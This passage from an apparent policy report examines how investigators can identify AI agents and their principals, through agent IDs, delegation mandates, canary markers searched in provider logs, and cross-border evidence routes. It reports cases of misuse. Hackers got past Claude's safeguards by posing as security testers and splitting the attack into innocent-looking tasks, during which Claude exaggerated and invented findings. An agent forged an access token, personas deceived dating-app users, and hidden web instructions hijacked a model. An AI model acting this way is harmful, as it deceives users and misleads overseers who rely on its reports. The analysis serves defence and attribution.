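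Some payments identify neither a supplier nor a principal. With x402, a system for paying websites in *stablecoins* (digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar), a seller may see only the address of a digital wallet. GLEIF cites 3.1 million agent payments, averaging 39 cents, through x402 on one blockchain in the 30 days to 29 May 2026 (a broader count gives more than 70 million). For payments this small, the full chain of checks may cost more than the payment is worth. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects blockchain finance to be the main testing ground for agents that trade with each other, because software can use a wallet without opening an account or passing customer checks. Gong doesn't think this makes blockchain finance safer.

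NIST, the American standards institute, is working on identity and authorization for AI agents inside organisations. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on this in February. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes its focus as agents that can access a company's systems and act in them with little supervision. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project. NIST staff have also begun a series of posts on agent identity, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

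Inside a company, the principal is usually obvious, but the company often can't tell which of its agents did what, as in the consumer-credit deployment where agents shared general-purpose accounts. Better internal identities would help outsiders only indirectly, by improving the records that an investigator eventually asks for.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up the question at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan reports that two working groups discussed whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, a distinction that existing standards have often blurred. A separate session covered how to trace delegation between agents. According to GLEIF's summary, an IETF draft would give agents identities and credentials distinct from those of users and devices.

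GLEIF doubts that anyone can soon agree on what an agent's identity is, since the models, tools and instructions that make up an agent all change. It would rather control what each agent may do and on whose authority. GLEIF is probably right when the goal is to find the principal, because the mandate leads to a person even if nobody can define the agent. But stopping one misbehaving agent among thousands with the same principal requires a way to identify that particular agent.

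Estonia plans to have the state link AI agents to a person. On 17 June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed the development of "AI ID codes" for agents acting on behalf of people, companies or other organisations. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) explains that an owner could, for example, let an agent view data but not change it, or draw up payments only within a set limit. No codes were in use at the time.

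A related project covers the other side of the transaction, where a public office has to check whom an agent represents. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* lists a budget of €1 million and a two-year term ending in April 2028. The project separates permission to read information, permission to act and approval by signature, so an agent that may fetch a tax record can't automatically file a tax return. Estonia has a head start because its residents already use state-issued digital identities and it has a system for recording who may act for whom. A code tied to one of those identities would be much harder to obtain under a false name than an account opened with a selfie.

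| Scheme | Stage | Who the scheme identifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed web traffic | In use | The software supplier |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | In use | The agent or its supplier to the merchant, the cardholder to the card's bank |
| x402 payments | In use | Neither, only a wallet |
| NIST project | Planned | An agent within an organisation |
| IETF draft | Under discussion | The agent, separately from its user |
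| Signed LEI with mandate | Mandate proposed | The company and the officer who gave authority |
| Pseudonymous registry | Proposed | The principal, to the registry |
| Estonian ID codes | In development | The person or organisation the agent acts for |

The schemes that identify a principal directly are mostly still plans. Banks are the exception, thanks to their customer checks.

### Copies, splits and mergers

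A passport belongs to one body. An agent can become two agents in a moment, and Chan and colleagues worked out in 2024 how its ID should change:

| What happens | What the ID should do |
| --- | --- |
| A user reopens a saved session | Stay the same |
| A session splits into two branches | Become two IDs, both linked to the original |
| Several instances combine into one system | Give the new system its own ID, linked to those of its parts |
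| Someone retrains the model on new data | Change the code for the system and link it to the old one |

These rules work only if the company hosting the agent notices the change. A user can combine two hosted agents in a program on his own computer, and the host will see only two ordinary sessions. He can also continue an old conversation by pasting it into a new session, with nothing linking the two. The host could look for suspicious similarities between a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues think this is invasive and may be suitable only when the stakes are high.

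If an agent's signing key is stored in an ordinary file, every copy of the agent can have the key too. Their signatures will all be equally valid, so a shop can't tell whether it is dealing with the original.

The reverse problem is an agent that keeps its key while everything else changes. An operator could build a good reputation under one identifier, then secretly replace the model with a malicious one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) notes that common systems for identifying cloud software confirm which machine or program is running, but not which AI model. It proposes recording a fingerprint of the model and checking whether the agent's behaviour still matches it. An honest upgrade might also trigger the check, so somebody would have to distinguish upgrades from malicious replacements.

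Copying an agent does not make its principal much harder to find, because ten thousand copies with Cedar's mandate all lead to Cedar. Mergers are a harder case. Suppose Cedar's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent combine into one agent to manage deliveries, and the merged agent then breaks into a competitor's system. Each company can say that the idea came from the other's half. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to record mergers, but their design has no specific rule for an agent with two principals. A sensible rule would require such an agent to carry both principals' names.

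### Agents that hire agents

Delegation creates a chain of mandates, and the last agent in the chain is the one that meets the seller. Suppose the finance chief lets Cedar's agent spend $10,000, and the agent passes on authority to three sub-agents, with a limit of $5,000 each. Every sub-agent's limit is lower than its parent's, so each chain looks valid on its own. But together the sub-agents can spend

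3 × $5,000 = $15,000,

which is more than the finance chief allowed. A seller who sees only one sub-agent can't detect this. Either the parent agent has to divide its limit, giving out no more than $10,000 in all, or a policy engine has to add up the spending of the whole family.

GLEIF has not decided whether an agent should be able to pass on its mandate to another agent. Otherwise, a human would have to issue a separate mandate to every agent. That would keep a person close to each action, but nobody will carefully approve 300 sub-agents that each exist for a few seconds, and an officer who clicks "approve all" adds little control. GLEIF's planned trial with supplier payments excludes chains of agents and agents that copy themselves. Starting with the simple case is reasonable, but it leaves these harder cases untested.

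With a longer chain, each counterparty also learns more about Cedar's internal organisation. Flanagan suggests that a service dealing with a sub-agent can often confirm the sub-agent's authority without learning who gave it. An investigator, however, would want the entire chain. One compromise would be to show the seller only that the chain is valid and keep the names in sealed records.

The chain would help most when Cedar's agent hires another business's agent. A court may have to decide whether the outside agent was Cedar's tool or an independent contractor. A signed mandate showing what Cedar authorised, and for how long, would be much better evidence than two conflicting sets of logs.

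### Lent and stolen credentials

If the managing director of Cedar lends the agent's credential to a friend, the friend's orders carry a valid signature in Cedar's name. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a teenager, where the identity check works but the alcohol still goes to the wrong person. Lenders take a risk, since any misconduct will count against their own record. That risk should discourage a company with a good reputation more than a new shell company.

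Theft is worse for the victim because the evidence against him will look unusually strong. Chan and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to challenge them, and they advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive. The water company's contractor had this problem with an ordinary password, and a cryptographic chain leading to his name would have been even harder to dispute.

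Attackers often target access tokens, many of which work for whoever presents them. In the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent forged one. In September, NIST issued final guidelines on protecting these tokens, described in *NIST Finalizes Guidelines on Protecting Online Identity and Access Tokens From Misuse* (NIST, 2026).

Terminal 3, a security company that contributed to GLEIF's paper, doesn't give the AI model access to the signing keys. The model plans a payment, and a separate program on secured hardware checks the plan against fixed rules and signs it if it complies. An attacker who hijacks the model through a hidden instruction on a web page therefore can't get a key from it. The attacker can still make the model request payments that the rules allow, so the rules need tight limits.

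Who holds the keys also matters to investigators. A company that runs its own agents usually keeps the keys on its own systems. If a cloud company holds them instead, a thief can attack the cloud company, and a court can order it to hand over evidence. GLEIF favours companies keeping their own keys for payments between large businesses.

### An agent in an ordinary browser

An agent can also bypass the whole system by clicking through pages in its user's browser. It sends no signature and presents no mandate. If the user is logged in to a shop, the order comes from the user's account, computer and usual internet address.

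The customer's account with the shop may identify the principal better than signed web traffic does, because the account leads to one customer, while the signature would have led to a software supplier with millions of users. But the shop doesn't learn that an agent placed the order. This matters if the customer says he never wanted 40 blenders, because the shop's records will show an ordinary purchase by a person.

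On a site that doesn't require a login, the shop has only the visitor's internet address, which many people may share. It could try to detect agents by their behaviour and ask suspected ones for an ID. But puzzles meant to separate people from software have become unreliable, and testing for inhuman speed fails if the agent slows down. Each additional test also annoys human visitors.

Chan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that websites should instead attract agents to a separate entrance, or "agent channel", where a site could ask for an ID. The channel would be faster and easier for software to use and would allow more requests. They thought websites might have to hurry, because agents were still bad at using pages designed for people but would soon improve. Agents have improved since then, so the channel now has to offer something beyond convenience, such as better prices or services that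 the ordinary page lacks. An honest business might well identify its agent in return for these benefits, but someone who wants to hide has little reason to use the channel while agents can still use the ordinary page.

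## Tracing an agent through its model provider's records

An agent that shows a website no credential may still leave a record with its model provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of more than 20 dating apps whose Chinese operator advertised its service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, run by its model Claude, talking to at least 25,000 people. A user who suspected a persona was AI could see only its messages, but Anthropic also had the persona's instructions and the accounts that were calling the model.

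The user and Anthropic each lacked information the other had. The user didn't know which AI company to ask, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception, because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service. Chocron and colleagues (2026) propose a way to connect the two.

### Planting a marker

They propose putting distinctive content, which they call a "canary", where the agent will read it, then having the provider search its records for that content. The canary has to be in the model's input because only the provider can link a call to an account. A watermark in the model's output can at best show which model wrote a text, and many customers may share that model.

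Suppose police are investigating the dating apps. They would proceed as follows:

1. They choose a secret set of markers and work them into messages to a persona. If an agent can't be contacted, they have to guess where it will go next and leave the markers there.
2. They note when the agent reads the markers.
3. They ask each AI company that might host the model to search a short period around that time, allowing for delays and inaccurate clocks.
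4. The company checks every session (one conversation or task) active in that period and ranks those that match.
5. The company warns or suspends the account holder, or gives police the results through a legal process.

The search takes place inside the company, so police don't see unrelated customers' sessions. Nobody has to register an agent in advance.

An *exact-text marker* is a specific string of characters, such as a random reference number or an unusual filename. It is easy to search for, but it may not reach the model intact. A voice agent may transcribe a code incorrectly, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before the model reads it.

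A *meaning-based marker* is a feature that should survive rewording, such as an angry tone or the layout of a charity's website. The provider looks for it with a trained classifier. One angry message is not enough to identify anyone, so police draw *k* markers at random from a longer list, and the provider reports any session in which it finds at least *m* of them. If *k* is 5 and *m* is 3, a session can lose two markers and still match.

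Investigators may not need to plant an exact-text marker, because any string works if the agent read it and no other session in the period contains it. For example, Hugging Face could have sent AI companies the unusual name of a file the intruder had opened, though OpenAI would have had to include its internal tests in the search.

### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings, playing both police and provider. For messaging, they generated 200,000 conversations of twelve turns each and used about 180,000 as the unmarked comparison set. For the web, they marked pages from a sample of 10,000 and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. For hacking, they had an agent attempt 15 security puzzles on purpose-built websites and used 150 unmarked sessions to measure false matches.

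When nothing altered the text on its way to the model, the researchers recovered every exact-text marker, both the reference codes from the conversations and the codes from the hacking sessions. On web pages, the best-placed visible markers survived more than 60% of the time, even after a language model had condensed the page.

With meaning-based markers, a stricter rule returns fewer innocent sessions but may miss more of the marked ones. The last column shows how many false matches to expect among 10,000 innocent sessions at each false-match rate.

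| Setting | Markers required | Marked sessions found | False-match rate | Innocent sessions returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messaging | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Messaging | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 200 |
| Web | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

The hacking result is the least certain because its 96.4% detection rate is based on only 28 marked sessions, of which the classifier caught 27. In both the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to analyze. The researchers did not control for length, so the detection rates may be somewhat inflated. The conversations were synthetic, and real customers' traffic is probably messier.

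An operator who expects markers can alter what the agent reads before the model sees it. This removes exact-text markers fairly easily. It weakened meaning-based markers slightly or greatly, depending on the setting and what the operator knew. But it also often removed information the agent needed, and the hacking agent solved fewer puzzles.

### How many innocent accounts would match?

The number of false matches depends on each marker's *base rate*, meaning how often the provider's classifier finds it in sessions that nobody marked. Suppose the base rate is 20% for every marker, police plant five, and the provider requires four. If the markers occur independently of one another, the chance that an innocent session contains exactly four is

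5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064,

and the chance that it contains all five is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032.

Together these come to 0.00672, or about 0.7%. If 10,000 innocent sessions were active in the period, each from a different account, the provider would return

10,000 × 0.00672 ≈ 67 innocent accounts.

If the search also finds the guilty account, that account is one of 68 matches. Requiring all five markers would reduce the innocent matches to about three, but would miss the guilty account if any marker was lost.

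The independence assumption is optimistic, because features tend to occur together. A page that looks like an online shop is also likely to have many navigation menus. In the hacking test, the classifier found an average of 6.3 of the 28 possible features in an unmarked session, a base rate of 22.5%. If the markers were independent, about 0.8% of unmarked sessions would match at least five of seven. The measured rate was 3.8%, nearly five times as high, although 150 sessions is a small sample.

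A large provider may also have far more than 10,000 sessions active at once. With a million, even the strictest messaging rule in the table would return about 2,000 innocent sessions. One search with meaning-based markers therefore gives investigators a list to narrow down, and suspending everyone on it would be reckless.

Repeating the test would help if the agent is still active. Police could plant a fresh set of markers the next day and search only the 67 innocent accounts and the guilty one. On the same assumptions, the expected number of innocent accounts that match again is

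67 × 0.00672 ≈ 0.45.

The real number would probably be higher, since an account whose normal work resembles the markers might match both times.

Exact text avoids most of this trouble. A standard random code has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so a chance match isn't a realistic worry. The risk is that another agent reads the same page, which police can make less likely by sending the code in a private message or giving each visitor a different one.

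### Whether the records still exist

A provider can search only the records it has kept. When customers' software calls its models, OpenAI stores monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a 30-day minimum for the company's most capable models, after which the company deletes the data automatically unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep it. CERT Polska published its first report on the Polish energy attack about a month after it happened, but its follow-up inquiry into the stopped turbine took more than three months. An investigator working at that pace would have to ask providers to preserve their records long before knowing which provider's records mattered.

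Providers don't keep such logs for every customer. OpenAI lets approved customers choose *zero data retention*, under which it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic at first refused this option for Fable 5, the strong general-purpose model it launched in June 2026, partly because criminals had stolen enterprise customers' credentials, which it said was hard to detect without monitoring traffic. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company dropped the requirement in September after businesses objected. Banks, hospitals and law firms had found the models difficult to use under the old rule, and Microsoft had restricted internal use of them.

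OpenAI and Anthropic are both building systems that look for misuse across many sessions without giving their staff access to the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a version in which the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system raises an alert, OpenAI receives its category and severity. Anthropic's version also lets the customer store the data.

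This is a reasonable answer to the privacy problem, but it makes a marker search harder. OpenAI's staff can't read the text, so to look for a filename they would need the customer's help or an automated search built for the purpose. A hospital whose access key had been stolen would have good reason to cooperate, but if the customer were the suspect, he would control the evidence against him.

### Whether the provider will search honestly

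Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider is honest, but a provider may have reason to hide a match. It could lose a paying customer, or the match could show that its own staff were running the agent. If the provider reports that it found nothing, police have no easy way to check. They could test the search by opening their own account, having an agent read a marker, and seeing whether the provider finds it. This would expose a provider that searches carelessly, but not one that hides matches only to protect a particular customer.

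Even an honest operator may be wrong about which company hosts the model. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of secretly using Claude to answer some requests to its Kimi model. If this is true, an investigator who knew that an agent used Kimi would ask Moonshot for records, but Anthropic would also have records of any requests Claude answered, under an account that didn't belong to the agent's operator.

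### Whose account is it?

A correct match can still lead to the wrong person. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, somebody used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The account came from a randomly generated email address and belonged to a reseller that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. A marker search would have found the reseller's account, but police would have needed the reseller's records to tell the customers apart.

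The dating-app studio also bought much of its access through resellers. Anthropic says such resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. Banning the accounts may have little lasting effect. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

Stolen keys are worse for tracing because they lead to the victim of the theft. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole an AI access key during one break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who traced those attacks to the account would have found the company whose key was stolen.

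The contents of a session can sometimes identify a person better than the account details can. The grant application described the laboratory and its high-containment facilities. A French-speaking member of the extortion group exposed the address of one of his servers and several access tokens for his Telegram bots. Mistakes like these have long helped investigators identify human hackers, and they are a good reason for providers to preserve session contents as well as payment records.

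### What AI and cloud companies ask their customers

Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic has reserved the right to check the identity of people on its Free, Pro and Max plans. It asks for an original government photo ID and rejects scans and photocopies. According to Techzine, the policy also covers biometric data but doesn't explain what triggers a check. it-daily's *New Anthropic Policy* reports that the checks don't apply to Team or Enterprise customers, or to API customers, whose own software calls the model. The policy therefore exempts many of the customers likely to run agents in large numbers, although a company that signs an enterprise contract presumably has to identify itself.

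A US government order in June 2026 showed a limit to what Anthropic knew about its users. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that Anthropic could not separate users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government relaxed the controls at the end of the month (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

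A provider can ban an account without knowing who is behind it, and that person can come back under another name. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse.

The United States has considered requiring customer checks one level below model providers, at the companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers run a "Customer Identification Program", similar to banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), cloud companies would also have had to report certain foreign customers' transactions that could be used to train AI models. They would also have had to identify the beneficial owner of every account, American or foreign, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious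 Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

The public comment period closed in April 2024, and the proposal then stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed it as not enacted when AGORA collected its text in March 2025. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 blog post from the identity-checking company VOVE ID, described the final rule as still pending. Companies would have a year to comply after a final rule was issued.

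The rule would give investigators a file on whoever rented a server, which they often lack now. But cloud companies would face the same problems with nominees and stolen identities as banks do, and banks' record on these checks gives little reason to expect that cloud companies would do better.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic has already attributed a large attack using its own records, without planted markers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a handful. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

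The records showed in unusual detail how the hackers worked. They had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Humans picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

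The provider's records are excellent evidence of intent, because they can show a person choosing the victim and approving the break-in. They are less reliable about what happened next, because Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work. Investigators therefore need to check any successful theft Claude reports in the transcript against the victim's systems.

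Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Outsiders had almost nothing with which to check this conclusion, though it may well be right. The company named no victims and published no internet addresses or other technical traces that another investigator could have compared with known attacks. It did not explain why it thought a state was responsible. The target list suggests espionage, but it doesn't identify a country. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only the hackers' use of Claude.

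The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. At the peak of the attack, the AI had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The mistake doesn't affect the attribution, but it shows why outsiders need evidence they can check.

Anthropic's 2026 report connects one operation against Ukrainian and European targets to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian hacking group. It gives an operator's nickname, names the malware and lists technical traces. Microsoft had separately described one of the methods in a July report. Another security company can test Anthropic's claims against its own customers' logs, which nobody could do with the 2025 report.

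### When there is no provider

Investigators cannot do a marker search if the operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own machine. Chocron and colleagues leave this case out of their protocol, and they are right that the protocol could not be adapted to it, because nobody keeps the records it would search. This option appeals most to the people investigators most want to find, since an honest business has little reason to give up the convenience of a hosted model to avoid being logged.

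An operator who uses an open-weight model can still leave a record. Many companies host such models for customers, and those companies can log calls as OpenAI and Anthropic do. An operator who runs the model himself may have to rent a powerful server. The cloud company then has a customer's name, a payment and the server's internet address, even if it never sees a prompt. The stalled American rule would have been most useful in these cases.

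Without provider records, investigators have to rely on the evidence they use against human hackers, such as payments and the choice of target. According to Anthropic's 2026 report, an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because lone criminals have run campaigns that until recently would have needed a skilled team.

The operator's own computer may hold the best evidence, because agents often save their instructions and notes between steps. If the victim had left a unique code in a file as a marker, and police later found that code in the agent's notes on a seized machine, that would be good evidence that the agent had read the file. But police would first have to find the machine by other means, and the operator might have wiped it.

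## Tracing across borders

Police can normally seize an agent's machine only in their own country, but the people, companies and records behind a single agent may be spread over several countries.

### Rules, trials and enforcement

"Jurisdiction" can mean any of three powers. *Prescriptive* jurisdiction is a country's power to make rules about some conduct, and *adjudicative* jurisdiction is its courts' power to try people for breaking them. *Enforcement* jurisdiction is the power to act on those rules, for example by searching a house, demanding a file or making an arrest.

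A country's power to make rules reaches further abroad than its power to hear cases or enforce the law. Most countries claim the right to punish a fraud committed abroad if it does enough harm at home, and their courts can usually hear the case. Some courts can convict a defendant who never appears. Enforcement mostly stops at the border, because police have no authority in another country without its permission.

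Tracing usually fails at enforcement, which is needed first to get the records and then to get the person. In the Olympic Destroyer case, for example, American prosecutors had a law to charge under and a court to hear the case, but the six officers they indicted were in Russia.

### One agent, five countries

Suppose a man manipulates a share price on a stock exchange in an EU country. He lives in a country that doesn't extradite its citizens, and he trades through a shell company in an offshore centre. His AI agent runs on a rented server in another EU country and calls a model hosted by a company in the United States. How hard he is to trace depends on which countries are involved.

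| What investigators in E need | Who has it | Route | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders and the customer file | Exchange and broker in E | Domestic demand | Days |
| Server rental, payments and login addresses | Cloud host in D | EU production order | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
| Name and payment details on the AI account | Model provider in C | Voluntary disclosure, or an EU order if the rules cover the provider | Days or weeks |
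| The agent's instructions and the model's answers | Model provider in C | Mutual legal assistance | About 10 months on average, by a 2013 estimate |
| The shell company's owner and director | Registry and formation agent in B | Request from one securities regulator to another | Varies with B |
| The man, his phone and his laptop | The man himself, in A | Mutual legal assistance and extradition | Possibly never |

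Investigators can't send all these requests on the first day. The broker's login records identify the cloud host, and the host's records may be the only ones that show which model provider the agent was calling. If investigators then wait 10 months for the agent's instructions, and A takes another 10 months to answer a request based on those instructions, 20 months will pass before anyone questions the man.

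American investigators working the same case could instead use a domestic warrant to get the model provider's records, and the cloud host's records too if an American company controlled them.

### How the requests work

The traditional route is *mutual legal assistance*, in which one government collects evidence for another, usually under a treaty. A prosecutor in E writes a request, and E's justice ministry sends it to the US Department of Justice. Lawyers there check it, an American prosecutor takes it to a judge, and the judge issues a warrant if the request meets American standards. The provider gives the data to the American authorities, who review it and send it to E.

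The 10-month average comes from a White House review group. A Council of Europe committee reported in 2014 that 6 to 24 months was normal among members of the Budapest Convention, the main existing treaty on cybercrime. Both figures are old, but the procedure has changed little.

Members of the Budapest Convention run contact points that are open day and night. One member can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days, so that investigators don't lose evidence before the full request arrives. If a model provider deletes its logs after 30 days, the preservation request has to arrive within that time.

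The US CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster route. It grew out of Microsoft's refusal to give American investigators emails stored in Dublin, even though they had an American warrant. The act requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. It also lets the United States make agreements that allow a partner's authorities to send orders directly to American companies. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The EU began negotiating in 2019, but progress was much slower.

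Britain sent American companies more than 20,000 orders in the agreement's first two years, while the United States sent British companies 63. Almost all the British orders were for live interception, so they provide little evidence of how well the agreement works for old records. British orders also can't target Americans or people in the United States.

The EU's e-Evidence regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, does something similar among all EU members except Denmark. A prosecutor in E can order the cloud host in D to identify a customer, without going through D's courts. An order for the content of files needs a judge and, in most cases, an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The host has 10 days to comply and risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't.

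Providers from outside the EU that serve customers there must appoint a representative to receive these orders, so in principle E could use an order against the American model provider. But the regulation covers data-processing services only if storage is a "defining component" of the service. It isn't clear that a service that answers prompts and keeps the logs for a month meets that test.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually bring in countries outside these arrangements. It provides for preserving and sharing electronic evidence of serious crimes, including those unrelated to hacking. More than 70 countries have signed it since October 2025, but it takes effect only after 40 have ratified it. The UN's convention on organised crime took almost three years to reach the same threshold. Human-rights groups object that the new treaty could help governments pursue critics abroad.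 The treaty lets a country refuse a request it believes is politically motivated, though some countries may not want to.

Securities regulators have an easier route. About 130 have signed a 2002 memorandum drawn up by their international organisation, IOSCO. They promise to get each other trading records, bank records and the names of people who control accounts, and a signatory's secrecy laws must not prevent this. E's regulator could therefore ask B's regulator about the shell company without involving prosecutors. The answer would be only as accurate as B's records of company owners. The memorandum also doesn't help a water company find out who tampered with its pumps.

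### Laws that block disclosure

Some companies can't answer a foreign request without breaking the law. American law bars many online services from giving a foreign government the content of their customers' communications without an American warrant, though they may volunteer account details. The table therefore has two rows for the model provider.

Under EU data protection law, a foreign court order isn't sufficient reason to hand over personal data unless a treaty supports it. A cloud host in D could be fined for obeying an order from outside the EU. China's 2021 Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. In Switzerland, anyone who gathers evidence for a foreign case without permission can go to prison.

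These laws protect dissidents as well as manipulators. A government might be just as interested in a dissident's prompts as in a manipulator's, and a rule that forced every provider to answer every foreign police force would expose both. But the laws also let an operator choose hosts in countries that are unlikely to cooperate with his victims' governments.

### The travel rule

Cross-border requests would matter less if payments carried the payer's name. In 2019, FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, extended its *travel rule* from bank transfers to cryptocurrency. The rule requires a crypto exchange to send the names of the payer and the recipient to the exchange that receives the money. If the man in A turned his profits into stablecoins and moved them from an exchange in E to one in another country, both exchanges should have his name or his company's.

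The rule works only if both ends apply it. FATF (2026) reports that 83% of the jurisdictions it surveyed have passed the necessary laws, up from 73% in 2025. 21 Analytics, which sells software for complying with the rule, gives the numbers behind the percentages as 91 of 109 this year and 85 of 117 last year. So only six more jurisdictions had the law. If the total had stayed at 117, the new figure would have been

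91 ÷ 117 = 78%,

and about half of the apparent progress would have disappeared.

Enforcement is much weaker. *FATF Finds Travel Rule Enforcement Lagging in 2026 VASP Update* (Richard M., 2026) reports that 55 of the 91 have never taken any action against a business over the rule, even a written finding. The other 36 make up 33% of the 109. Some of the 55 may have few crypto businesses to supervise, but exchanges in the rest have little reason to fear being caught.

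An exchange in E that sends money to a country without the rule may get no confirmation of who received it. If it refuses the transfer, it loses business to exchanges that don't ask. The man can also send the stablecoins to a wallet he controls himself, where no business at the other end has checked his identity. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), from a coalition of public bodies and companies, found that no one is responsible for identifying who controls a crypto wallet, and that the government offices that receive reports of suspicious payments can't match them across borders.

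### Choosing a flag

Shipping has a longer record of people choosing whose rules apply to them. Every ship needs a nationality, and the country that registers it, the *flag state*, is mainly responsible for policing it on the high seas. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for a "genuine link" between ship and flag but doesn't define one. For a fee, many countries register ships whose owners, crews and cargoes have no connection to them. An owner can therefore choose a country with little interest in investigating him.

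Many owners in Russia's *shadow fleet* have done this. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) describes the fleet as up to 1,000 ageing, obscurely owned ships that carry sanctioned Russian goods, mostly oil. As sanctions pushed respectable registers to drop these ships, more of them began to use false flags, claiming registration in countries that had never registered them. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air counted 90 falsely flagged ships in September 2025, six times as many as in December 2024.

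Lying about a flag is riskier than buying a genuine one from an indifferent country, because other states can act more easily against a falsely registered ship. A ship with no valid nationality loses the protection of a flag state, and a foreign warship may board it to check its papers. Norway recently detained a sanctioned Chinese-owned ship over a false registration, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026).

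### The Eagle S

On 25 December 2024 the tanker Eagle S, part of the shadow fleet, dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland for about 90 kilometres. It damaged five cables between Finland and Estonia, four for telecommunications and one, Estlink 2, for electricity. The ship flew the flag of the Cook Islands, in the South Pacific.

After the first cable failed, the Finnish authorities quickly identified the ship and contacted it at 3:20 p.m. The crew falsely said that both anchors were up and secure. The ship carried on for more than three hours and cut four more cables. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) explains that the authorities then urged the crew to enter Finland's territorial sea, where armed officers boarded the ship and took control.

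The cables lay outside that territorial sea, in Finland's *exclusive economic zone*. In such a zone, a coastal state has special rights over fish, oil and other resources, but foreign ships are mostly free to sail. Finland let the ship go in March 2025 but kept its captain and two other officers, who went on trial in August.

According to the Helsinki District Court's *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025), prosecutors alleged that the defendants knew the anchor's winch was in poor repair and deliberately neglected their duties, but not that they set out to cut cables. On 3 October 2025 the court dismissed the case without deciding whether they were guilty. It accepted that the damage had caused very serious economic losses in Finland, but it classified the event as an "incident of navigation". Under Article 97 of the sea convention, only the flag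 state or the officers' home countries can prosecute a crew for such an incident.

Article 97 is a reaction to a 1926 collision between a French steamer, the Lotus, and a Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and the international court of the time allowed it. Shipowners and sailors disliked that an officer could be tried in any country for a mistake at sea, so later treaties reversed the result.

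The Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the dismissal on 27 August 2026. A note on the judgment in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases, sets out its reasoning:

1. A crime takes place where its effects occur as well as where the offender is, so this one took place in Finland and also aboard a Cook Islands ship.
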